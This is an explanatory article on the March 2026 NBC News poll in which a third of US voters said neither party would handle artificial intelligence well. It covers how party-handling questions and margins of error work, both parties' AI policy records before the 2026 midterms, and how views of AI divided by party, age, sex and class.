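# Voter distrust of both US parties on AI: the March 2026 NBC News poll and the 2026 midterms

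## Party-trust polling and the parties' AI records before March 2026

In a national NBC News poll that ended on March 3, 2026, a third of registered voters said neither major US party would do a good job of dealing with artificial intelligence (AI), a larger share than chose either the Republicans or the Democrats. On November 3, Americans voted in the midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's term and decide which party controls each chamber of Congress. How much the poll result meant for those elections depends partly on how pollsters ask such questions and partly on what the two parties had already done about AI.

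### How pollsters measure trust in a party

US pollsters have long asked voters party-handling questions, such as which party would do a better job on crime or the economy. The political scientists Jane Green and Will Jennings collected 10,920 survey items on party competence from five countries for *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*. The wordings varied ("handle best", "do a better job", "trust to do a better job"), but Green and Jennings judged that they all measure much the same opinion.

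Pollsters usually summarize the answers as the party advantage, the share choosing one party minus the share choosing the other. In the topline from NBC News (2026), the pollster's document of question wordings and overall results, 48% of voters preferred the Democrats on health care and 28% preferred the Republicans, an advantage of D+20. On border security, the Republicans led by 53% to 26%, or R+27.

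That subtraction throws away everyone who picked neither party, and how many people do so depends a good deal on whether the pollster mentions the possibility. Some party-handling questions are a forced choice, with only the two parties as answers. NBC's issue-by-issue question is looser. It offers "both about the same", and it tells voters who think neither party would do a good job to say so, which makes "neither good" an offered answer. Earlier in the same interview NBC asked which party would better handle the issues the voter thought most important, and there "neither" was a volunteered answer: interviewers recorded it only if the voter brought it up. Just 5% did. On the issue-by-issue question, between 9% and 17% answered "neither good" on every issue apart from AI. (Some of that gap must come from the subject, since people tend to have a favorite party on the things they care about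 most. But the offer surely accounts for some of it too.)

Party advantage compares the parties on one issue. A net rating measures how much people like something in general, and is the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative view. In March 2026 the Republican Party's net rating was −14 and the Democratic Party's was −22. The same voters preferred a Democratic Congress to a Republican one by 50% to 44%, so many of them planned to vote for a party they did not much like.

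All these figures have a margin of error, which is how far chance in sampling would usually move a result. NBC's is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a share near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031. The 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, which means that if NBC repeated the poll many times, about 95 results in 100 would be within 3.1 points of the true share.

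One party's lead over another has a larger margin of error than either party's share, because a voter who switches sides changes both shares. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of voters backed the Democrat in their House district and 46% the Republican. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, but the margin on the lead was about 6, so Fox rightly described the six-point lead as right at the edge of the margin. When only about four in ten voters pick either party, the margin on the lead in a poll of 1,000 is closer to four points, so a lead of one or two points is effectively a tie.

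None of this measures salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes. A voter can have a firm view on AI and still vote on grocery prices. When NBC read voters a list of nine issues in March 2026 and asked which was the most important facing the country, AI was not on the list. Voters could raise it only as "some other issue", and 1% named any other issue. That is weak evidence of low salience, since people mostly choose from the options they hear. AI's absence from the list does show that the pollsters did not yet count it among the country's main issues.

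### Issue ownership

Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Health care and border security are standard examples. The theory's best-known statement, Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), argues that campaigns matter because they set the criteria by which voters choose. Each candidate emphasizes the issues on which their party has the better reputation, and voters favor the candidate whose party they think more competent on the problems that worry them. Petrocik tested this on US presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news coverage and voters' accounts of the country's important problems. Candidates stressed different problems, and results followed voters' concerns. Those concerns also affected individual votes after controlling for the standard predictors of how people vote.

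Health care and border security are examples of issue ownership in NBC's long-running poll series. Democrats have led on health care in every reading since October 1991, by as little as 6 points (December 2013) and as much as 48 (March 1993). Republicans have led on border security by at least 27 points in every reading since October 2021. Fox's January 2026 poll also had Democrats ahead on health care, by 21 points, and Republicans ahead on border security, by 15.

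Party loyalty explains much of issue ownership, but parties also have reputations apart from it. In a survey analysis on the London School of Economics blog, LSE (2022), Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party better on all six issues tested. But independents looked much like the sample as a whole. They favored Democrats on health care, poverty and the environment, and Republicans on national security and terrorism.

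It is less certain how long a party's advantage on an issue lasts. Green and Jennings found that between 1980 and 2013 the Democrats had no issue that they clearly and stably owned. Welfare and housing was their best issue until about 2000, when the environment replaced it. NBC's polls also show some fast shifts. Immigration went from a 6-point Democratic lead in October 2020 to a 9-point Republican lead a year later, and the economy went from a 21-point Republican lead in September 2023 to an exact tie in March 2026.

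Egan's *Partisan Priorities* found that when parties hold power, they give the issues they own priority in lawmaking and spending, but they do not perform better on those issues or offer more popular policies. If Egan is right, a party could come to own a new issue such as AI by visibly making it a priority. By early 2026 both parties had done a fair amount about AI, but neither had a record that was simple for voters to understand.

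### The Republican record: federal deregulation and the fight over preemption

On October 30, 2023, Democratic President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that set broad safety, security and civil rights requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. On January 23 he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of that aim, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

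The White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, 2025, along with three more orders on buying only "ideologically neutral" AI models for the government, speeding up permits for data centers, and AI exports. The plan proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations" while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws", but it did not specify which laws fell into each category. In November, the administration added the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025).

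Little of this caused trouble inside the party except preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. House Republicans tried to achieve something close to it by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's large tax and spending bill. They chose that bill because budget rules let it pass the Senate with a bare majority, while ordinary bills need 60 votes. The House passed it early on May 22, 2025 (Peller, Pecorin and Jones, 2025, *Republican-led House passes Trump agenda bill by a single vote*). (The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists the vote under May 21 because the House was still in that day's session.) The count was 215 to 214, with one member voting present and every Democrat who voted opposing the bill. Because members were voting on the whole bill, the result is weak evidence of what they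 thought of the AI clause.

As the Senate considered the moratorium, its supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow US companies in their competition with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who led the effort, that complying with 50 sets of rules was hard to imagine. But Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter of protest, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did groups including the conservative Heritage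 Foundation.

Cruz agreed to weaken the moratorium. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes a version that would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband. Cruz also negotiated exemptions for child safety and for musicians' voices with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI voice cloning. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1.

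The vote shows that Republican leaders could not keep their party united on preemption when governors and parents' groups opposed it, not that 99 senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and he said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media remarked that the moratorium had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. The bill went on without the AI provision. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* records a 51–50 Senate vote, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, a 218–214 House vote on July 3, and Trump's signature on July 4.

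A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in early December. Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on indirect pressure. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Trump also asked two advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI.

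The 90 days ended on March 11, 2026, eight days after NBC finished its interviews. The voters in that poll were therefore judging the policy before its main practical test, which was determining which states would lose what.

### The Democratic record: state laws and a divided party

Out of power in Washington, Democrats made their AI policy mostly in the states. By December 2025, various states had passed laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, AI transparency and other topics, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Democratic governors signed several of the best-known laws. In May 2024, Jared Polis of Colorado signed one that requires companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It is the only state law that Trump's December 2025 executive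 order criticizes by name, on the ground that it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in December, shortly after Trump's order.

Republican states were also regulating AI, which is one reason not to read this as the start of Democratic ownership of the issue. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* lists acts from Utah and Texas, both of which have Republican governors, alongside Colorado's act and a New York City ordinance. A Texas voter who wanted rules for AI had no obvious reason to credit Democrats for them.

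Democrats' other problem was that they disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Polis signed the Colorado law despite open misgivings about its effect on the industry, and in August 2025 he signed a bill delaying it until the end of June 2026. Newsom had vetoed in September 2024 a stricter California safety bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. Its opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, so the state's Democrats had to consider jobs and tax revenue as well as AI's risks.

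Data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, caused a similar split. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed a $20 billion Amazon project in June 2025. That December Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Democrats in Congress were united against the ban on state AI laws (the only vote to keep it came from a Republican, Thom Tillis of North Carolina), but they could oppose it without agreeing on what those laws should say.

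### What voters wanted at the end of 2025

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, starting the day after Trump signed the preemption order. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group wanted caution. Sixty-three percent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

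Respondents were split over who should oversee AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26% and Congress 24%, a three-way tie given the margin of error of 3 points. Only 11% chose the president, in the same week that Trump had claimed a leading role. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation.

The 8-in-10 figure probably overstates support for caution somewhat, since few people will argue against being careful when the alternative is haste. The wording is less likely to explain the split over oversight. Half of these voters chose either the states or Congress, dividing almost evenly between the two regulators at issue in the preemption fight, and more than a quarter trusted the companies to oversee themselves. Most voters would have supported a party that promised "careful AI", but the party would have lost that majority once it said who would be in charge.

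Unlike Fox, YouGov asked about the parties, in a survey of 1,081 adult citizens from December 23 to 26 that covered 27 issues. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025), 18% said the Democrats did a better job on AI and 20% said the Republicans did, a difference well inside the 3.9-point margin of error. Another 30% answered "both about the same", the highest share for any issue on the list, and 33% were not sure. The parties' combined share of 38% was the lowest for any issue, and the next lowest was 48%, on redistricting.

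Neither party had a clear advantage with the public on AI two months before the NBC poll. But YouGov did not offer "neither" as an answer, so respondents who doubted both parties could only call them equal or say they were unsure. Some of those who gave these answers may have distrusted both parties, while others may never have thought about the issue.

### Control of Congress

Republicans held both chambers of Congress going into 2026. They had won the House by 220 seats to 215 in 2024, so Democrats needed a net gain of three seats for a majority. Republicans also held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats needed a net gain of four to take control, because Vice President Vance could break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans. All 435 House seats and 35 Senate seats were on the ballot in November.

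The most direct stake for AI policy was federal preemption of state laws. Only Congress could turn Trump's December order into a national law that overrode state AI laws, and each chamber's majority party largely decides which bills come to a vote. Even with 53 senators, Republicans would need Democratic votes to reach 60 on an ordinary bill. If they lost the House, they could no longer try to pass preemption through budget reconciliation without Democratic support.

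## What the NBC News poll asked and what voters answered

The Democratic firm Hart Research Associates and the Republican firm Public Opinion Strategies conduct the NBC News poll together. WFMJ's *Frustration with Trump gives Democrats an opening a year before the midterms*, an article on NBC's October 2025 poll, names Jeff Horwitt of Hart and Bill McInturff of Public Opinion Strategies as the pollsters in charge. Pairing the firms makes it harder for either party to dismiss a result as the other side's work, but it does less to guard against vague questions, and the question about AI was fairly vague.

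The March 2026 NBC News poll surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3. It reached 620 by cellphone and 309 through an online survey sent by text message. The remaining 71 presumably answered on landlines.

The sample was evenly split between the parties, with 42% Democrats or Democratic leaners, 42% Republicans or Republican leaners, and 12% strict independents. In the 2024 presidential election, 45% said they had voted for Trump and 44% for Kamala Harris, which is close to the real result (Trump won the popular vote by about a point and a half). On AI, the two parties drew roughly equal but small shares of voters. Both shares would have been large if voters had simply backed their own side.

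On the second day, the pollsters added questions about US military action against Iran and asked them of the remaining 753 voters, so about three-quarters of the interviews took place while that action was in the news. There is no way to tell whether it affected voters' answers about AI.

### The party-handling question

In question 18, the pollsters asked voters which party would do a better job on each issue, varying the order of the parties' names. Voters had already rated Trump, both parties, several other politicians and AI itself, and had chosen the most important issue facing the country. The pollsters offered "both about the same" and "neither good" as answers but did not offer "not sure".

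Each voter judged seven issues. Six were the same for everyone, and the seventh was constitutional rights for half the sample and democracy for the other half. The question of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks came ten questions later, so it could not have influenced these answers.

On "dealing with artificial intelligence", 19% chose the Democrats and 20% the Republicans. Another 24% said both would do about the same, 33% said neither would do a good job, and 4% were not sure. The table compares these results with those for the other seven issues. Its last column adds the Democratic and Republican shares, and a dash means NBC News printed no figure.

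| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Both about the same | Neither good | Not sure | Named a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights (half the sample) | 46 | 39 | 6 | 9 | – | 85 |
| Democracy (half the sample) | 47 | 36 | 7 | 10 | – | 83 |
| Economy | 40 | 40 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 80 |
| Immigration | 34 | 46 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 80 |
| Border security | 26 | 53 | 8 | 13 | – | 79 |
| Health care | 48 | 28 | 7 | 17 | – | 76 |
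| Crime | 25 | 47 | 14 | 14 | – | 72 |
| Artificial intelligence | 19 | 20 | 24 | 33 | 4 | 39 |

Only 39% of voters named a party on AI, while at least 72% did on every other issue. AI also had the highest share for each answer that didn't favor a party. Its "neither good" share was nearly twice the next highest, 17% on health care, and its "both about the same" share was ten points above the next highest, on crime.

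NBC's topline ranks the eight issues by the Republicans' advantage, which doesn't show how many voters picked either party. AI is at R+1 (NBC prints it as "R-1", where the hyphen is not a minus sign), directly above the economy, on which the parties tied exactly. Despite the similar margins, four in five voters picked a party on the economy, while only two in five did on AI.

General dissatisfaction with both parties can explain only part of the 33% who said "neither good" on AI. The same 1,000 people were asked about the economy, and just 12% said "neither good" on that question. So at least 21% of all voters said "neither good" on AI but gave some other answer on the economy. Voters who reject both parties on every issue can make up little more than a third of those who rejected both on AI.

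Party loyalty was weak on AI too. Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 42% of the sample, but only 20% of voters chose the Republicans on AI, so at most 48% of that group (20 ÷ 42) chose their own party. The same calculation for the Democrats gives at most 45%. On border security, by contrast, the share of voters who chose the Republicans was 11 points larger than the share who were Republicans or leaned that way, so some independents or Democrats must have chosen them too.

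### The margin of error on the one-point gap

The margin of error on the gap between the parties is easy to work out if each voter scores +1 for choosing the Republicans, −1 for choosing the Democrats and 0 for any other answer. The average score is then the Republican lead, 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01.

Next comes the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. It equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Both +1 and −1 become 1 when squared, so the average squared score is just the share of voters who named either party, 0.39. The square of the average is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The margin at 95% confidence is therefore:

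1.96 × √((0.39 − 0.0001) ÷ 1,000) = 0.039, or about 3.9 points.

Republicans had a measured lead of one point on AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a Democratic lead of about three points to a Republican lead of about five. The poll therefore does not establish that Republicans were ahead.

Even 3.9 points is probably too small. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the electorate, and this weighting usually makes estimates less precise. NBC's printed margin matches the simple formula for a random sample, which doesn't account for weighting. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) does account for weighting in the margin for a national survey that October. The simple formula gives 2.7 points for the 1,289 registered voters Marist interviewed, but Marist reported 3.7. Weighting had increased the variance by a factor of 1.82,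 called the "design effect", and the margin grows by the square root of that factor, about 1.35.

If NBC's design effect were the same, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 5.2 points. The design effect may well differ, since the two polls recruited people differently, but the figure gives an idea of how much weighting can affect the margin.

The lead of "neither good" over either party is much less likely to be due to chance. Its 33% is 13 points above the Republicans' 20%, and the margin of error on that gap, calculated the same way, is 4.4 points, or about 6 with Marist's design effect. Its nine-point lead over "both about the same" also exceeds the margin of error, which is 4.6 points, or 6.3 with the design effect. So chance cannot plausibly explain why "neither good" was the most common answer.

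### Comparison with earlier years

The topline lists more than 150 earlier results for the seven other issues, and "neither good" was below 33% in all of them. The highest was 28%, on the economy in October 1993, followed by 26% on immigration in both November 2005 and July 2007.

Those three polls covered all adults, and people who have not registered to vote may well think less of both parties. The highest result that NBC marks as coming from registered voters only is 22%, on immigration in September 2006 and August 2010. The record covers only the issues that NBC asked about in March 2026, so a higher figure on another issue is possible.

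The share of voters who named a party on AI, 39%, was low but not a record. Only 29% named a party on crime in May 1994 (9% the Democrats and 20% the Republicans), and 39% did in November 1994. On health care, 37% named one in June 1998. But most of the people who declined to choose on crime in May 1994 rated the parties equally, with 52% of voters answering "both about the same" and only 15% "neither good". On AI, "neither good" was the more common answer.

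The May 1994 poll is also a slightly questionable benchmark. By July, the "both about the same" share had fallen from 52% to 33% on crime and from 38% to 18% on health care. Opinion rarely moves that fast on two subjects at once. The pollsters may have asked the question differently in May, although the topline lists no change.

Apart from that poll, voters in the 1990s were generally much less willing to name a party than they are now. On crime, between 39% and 58% did so in all the other polls from 1993 to 1999, compared with 72% in March 2026. On the economy, the share was as low as 44% in July 1992, when 35% said both parties would do about the same, and it had risen to 80% by 2026. The AI result stands out more in 2026 than it would have thirty years ago, partly because voters have become so partisan about nearly everything else.

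Immigration in November 2005 is the closest earlier match for AI in these results. That month, 25% of voters named the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, while 21% said both would do about the same, 26% said neither would do a good job and 9% were not sure. The share naming a party on immigration first passed 70% in April 2016, during Trump's first successful campaign for president, and reached 82% in October 2020. Voters can evidently come to see a big difference between the parties on an issue where many once saw none. But this took more than a decade, and immigration had been an issue in American politics long before 2005, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the same might happen with AI.

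The topline prints no earlier result for AI itself. There is no telling from this poll whether 33% was up or down on the year before, or whether voters had ever thought better of the parties on the subject. The results on the other issues at least give no sign that voters were souring on both parties in general. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the "neither good" share fell on five of the seven, including a drop from 16% to 12% on the economy. It stayed at 9% on constitutional rights and rose by a single point on health care. (Most of these changes are small enough to be chance.)

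### How far the answers amount to distrust

The Washington Times (2026) reported on March 12 that voters "don't trust either political party" to deal adequately with the problems AI will create. The newspaper gave the party figures correctly. "Trust" is a reasonable paraphrase, but the pollsters did not use the word, and it only loosely matches the answers.

Saying that neither party would do a good job is close to saying that one trusts neither. "Both about the same" is harder to interpret, because a voter might choose it after judging both parties reasonably competent, judging both hopeless, or having no idea what either has done about AI. If the 33% who answered "neither" are counted as distrusting both parties, the total could be anywhere from 33% to 57% of the sample, because NBC's results don't show how many of the "about the same" voters also distrust both.

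Naming a party also doesn't prove that a voter trusts it. The question is comparative, so a voter who expects both parties to do a bad job can still expect the Republicans to do better than the Democrats. That voter could truthfully name the Republicans or name neither party, and different people would presumably choose differently.

Some of the people who answered "neither good" may also have had no firm view. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, which did not offer "neither", almost the same share named a party on AI as in NBC's poll, but 33% said they were not sure, compared with 4% in NBC's. Many people who would have told YouGov they were unsure seem to have told NBC that neither party would do a good job. The evidence is only suggestive, because YouGov's sample included people who are not registered to vote, who tend to follow politics less closely.

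Voters will also name a party on AI when pressed to choose. In April 2026, Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* reported that 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, so almost everyone picked a party. Those voters had not necessarily changed their minds in the six weeks since NBC's poll.

The question left voters to interpret the phrase "dealing with artificial intelligence". Some may have thought of layoffs, and others of children using chatbots or a data center being built outside town. A voter who wants strict rules and one who wants the government to stay out could both have answered "neither good". A party that tried to win over one of them might put off the other.

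The question also does not measure how important AI is to voters. NBC's list of the country's most important issues left out AI. Inflation and threats to democracy tied for first place on that list, with 26% each.

### How news outlets reported the poll

Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* misreported the party result. It said that a majority of voters had said neither party was adequately dealing with the threat of AI. In fact, 33% said neither party would do a good job, too far below a majority for sampling error to explain the difference. Adding the voters who answered "both about the same" would bring the total to 57%, but those voters could have said neither would do a good job and did not. Gizmodo also changed the question. The pollsters asked which party *would* do a better job, not how well the parties were already doing, and did not call AI a threat.

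Angelo's March 9 Fortune article, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (2026), left out the party question and was mainly about AI's unpopularity. In the poll, 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, a net rating of −20. Angelo described this as the third-worst result, while The Washington Times put AI second from the bottom. Both were right, but on different measures. Of the 14 people, groups and other names that voters rated, only Iran had a smaller share of positive views than AI, but both Iran and the Democratic Party had a worse net rating.

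Only 22% of voters had a *very* negative view of AI, so "hate", the word both Fortune and Gizmodo put in their headlines, is too strong. More voters had a very negative view of the Democrats (35%), the Republicans (36%) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency carrying out Trump's deportations (47%). ICE's net rating of −18 was still slightly better than AI's, because many more voters viewed ICE positively. On AI, 27% of voters were neutral, compared with 6% on ICE.

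## How views of AI divided by party, age and sex

Most voters in the March 2026 NBC News poll had no strong feelings about AI. Of those polled, 26% viewed it positively (21% somewhat and 5% very), 46% viewed it negatively (24% somewhat and 22% very), and 27% were neutral. Of the 14 people, groups and other names that voters rated, only Pope Leo XIV and the comedian Stephen Colbert had a smaller share of very negative ratings than AI.

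Near the end of the interview, the pollsters asked voters to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, and the result was more negative. Fifty-seven percent said the risks outweigh the benefits, 34% said the opposite, 2% volunteered "a little of both" and 7% were not sure. The share who saw more risk than benefit was 11 points larger than the share with a negative view of AI, so at least 11% of voters saw more risk than benefit but did not report a negative view. Many of them were presumably neutral about AI, but this question offered no middle answer.

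### AI's place on the list

With a net rating of −20, AI came 12th of the 14, just below ICE (−18), just above the Democratic Party (−22) and far above Iran (−53). The two-point gaps on either side of it are much too small to establish that order. A net rating has its own margin of error, which follows from the same formula as the margin on a party's lead. For AI it is:

1.96 × √((0.72 − 0.04) ÷ 1,000) = 0.051, or about 5 points.

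Here 0.72 is the share of voters with a positive or negative view, and 0.04 is the square of the net rating. The margin for ICE is about 6 points.

The margin of error on the gap between AI and ICE would be about 8 points if views of the two were unrelated. It would be smaller if people who like one tend to like the other, but even a correlation of 0.9, which is implausibly high, would leave it at 2.6 points. Another poll taken the same week could easily have put AI above ICE, or below the Democrats.

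Every politician on the list also had a negative net rating, from Secretary of State Marco Rubio at −7 to Gavin Newsom at −18. The pollsters didn't include any industries or other technologies, so the ranking can't show whether voters disliked AI more than, say, social media or oil companies.

### The party split

The topline gives only totals for these questions. The results by group come from NBC's article on the poll, which NBC News Clone's *Poll* reproduces in rewritten form. Republicans divided evenly, with 33% positive and 33% negative. Among independents, 26% were positive and 48% negative, and among Democrats 20% and 56%. (Combining the three groups in proportion to their size gives 26% positive and 45% negative, close to the published totals, so the copied figures look sound.)

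The net ratings were 0 for Republicans, −22 for independents and −36 for Democrats. The sample included about 420 people who were Republicans or leaned Republican, and about as many who were Democrats or leaned Democratic. For a share near 50% in a group that size, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 4.8 points. Weighting probably makes the real margin larger. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026), a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, the published margin for a group of 405 people was 6.6 points, compared with 4.9 by the simple formula.

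The 36-point gap between Republicans' and Democrats' net ratings is much larger than its margin of error, which is about 11 points, or 15 if weighting widened it as much as it did for that AP-NORC Center group. The independents' position between the parties is less certain because NBC interviewed only about 120 strict independents. The 14-point difference between them and Democrats has a margin of error of about 17 points, so independents may have disliked AI just as much as Democrats did.

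In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavorably, while 53% of Republicans viewed it favorably. Overall, 43% of respondents were favorable and 54% unfavorable, with almost nobody in between. NBC's positive and negative shares were both lower, probably because its poll offered "neutral" as an answer.

### Age, sex, class and use of AI

Of the groups NBC reported, voters aged 18 to 34 and women aged 18 to 49 viewed AI most negatively, with net ratings of −44 and −41. Men over 50 and upper-class voters viewed it most positively, both at +2. The two most negative groups overlap, since both include women under 35. Each made up about a quarter of the sample, or some 250 people, so the margin of error on its net rating is roughly 10 points. The 3-point difference between them is therefore too small to show which group was more negative.

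Other pollsters also found women more negative about AI than men. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 47% of men and 32% of women agreed that AI is good for America, in a survey taken a week after NBC's. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Yet Pew also found that women were almost as likely as men to use chatbots (47% compared with 50%), although men were more likely to use them every day.

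The results for age are less consistent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, against 37% of those 50 and over. That fits NBC's result. But when Pew asked in June whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, the oldest adults were at least as concerned as the young. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 59% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 55% of those under 30.

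Men under 55 were the group most favorable to AI in a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, with 63% viewing it favorably (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). Navigator recruited its respondents from an opt-in online panel, whose members may be more at ease with technology than the average voter. Its cutoff of 55 also groups men in their early fifties with younger men. Even so, the disagreement between the polls is a reason not to treat NBC's −44 as a precise measure of what young people think.

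Richer and better-educated people were more positive in several polls. Fox found that 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 a year viewed AI favorably, while 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavorably. In Napolitan's survey, 56% of people with postgraduate education agreed that AI is good for America.

Office workers also used AI more. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past two or three months, including 77% of professionals and managers, 74% of other white-collar workers, 50% of blue-collar workers and 30% of retirees. Only 26% of voters had a positive view of AI, so at least 30% of all voters must have used it recently without viewing it positively.

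The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and interviewed most of them again that summer. In the first survey, 46% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, according to the center's August topline, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. By summer, the share expecting a negative impact had risen to 54% among non-users and fallen to 29% among heavy users.

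### The jobs explanation

Micah Roberts of Public Opinion Strategies, one of the two firms behind the NBC poll, attributed the age and sex differences largely to work. He said that fears about jobs were especially relevant to young voters and women under 50, and that dislike of AI fell as education rose. He said of the differences in AI use between occupations, "There's clearly a work component that is tied to this."

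Some young people had grounds for worry. NBC's article cites Stanford researchers who found a 16% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the industries most exposed to generative AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reported in August that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios added that the real share is probably smaller. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

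But the age gap is hard to explain mainly by people's fear for their own jobs. The youngest adults were the most negative about AI's effect on the country, yet in Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of people under 30 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Excluding those who weren't working, the shares were about 33% and 48%.

Young people were also more pessimistic about subjects that have little to do with work. In the summer survey, 67% of people under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. The gap on jobs was smaller, 69% to 50%. Young people may worry most about AI's effect on jobs, but many older people share that worry, and far fewer share their concern about the environment.

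Worry about jobs also does not easily explain the differences by education. The same NBC article describes research by the AI company Anthropic that found that women, and more educated and better-paid workers, were at higher risk in the most exposed professions. Women were more negative about AI, but educated and affluent people were more positive, perhaps because many of them already found AI useful at work or thought they could find another job.

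### How the partisan gap opened

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which is based on a survey of 5,023 adults. The share of all adults who were more concerned hardly changed, because falling concern among Republicans offset rising concern among Democrats.

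Most of the rise among Democrats had come earlier. The share who were more concerned than excited was 31% in 2021, then rose 15 points by 2023 and another 5 by mid-2025. Tech Brew (2025) points out that concern rose in all groups between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI hard to avoid in the news. Biden was president throughout that period, so opposition to Trump's AI policy cannot explain that increase.

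By early 2026 Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In the first edition of Annenberg's spring results, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, against 35% of Republicans. NBC's gap was almost twice as wide, although the two surveys overlapped in time. NBC asked how people felt about AI, while Annenberg asked for a forecast and let people answer that good and bad effects would balance, as about a third did. NBC also interviewed only registered voters, who tend to be more partisan than other citizens.

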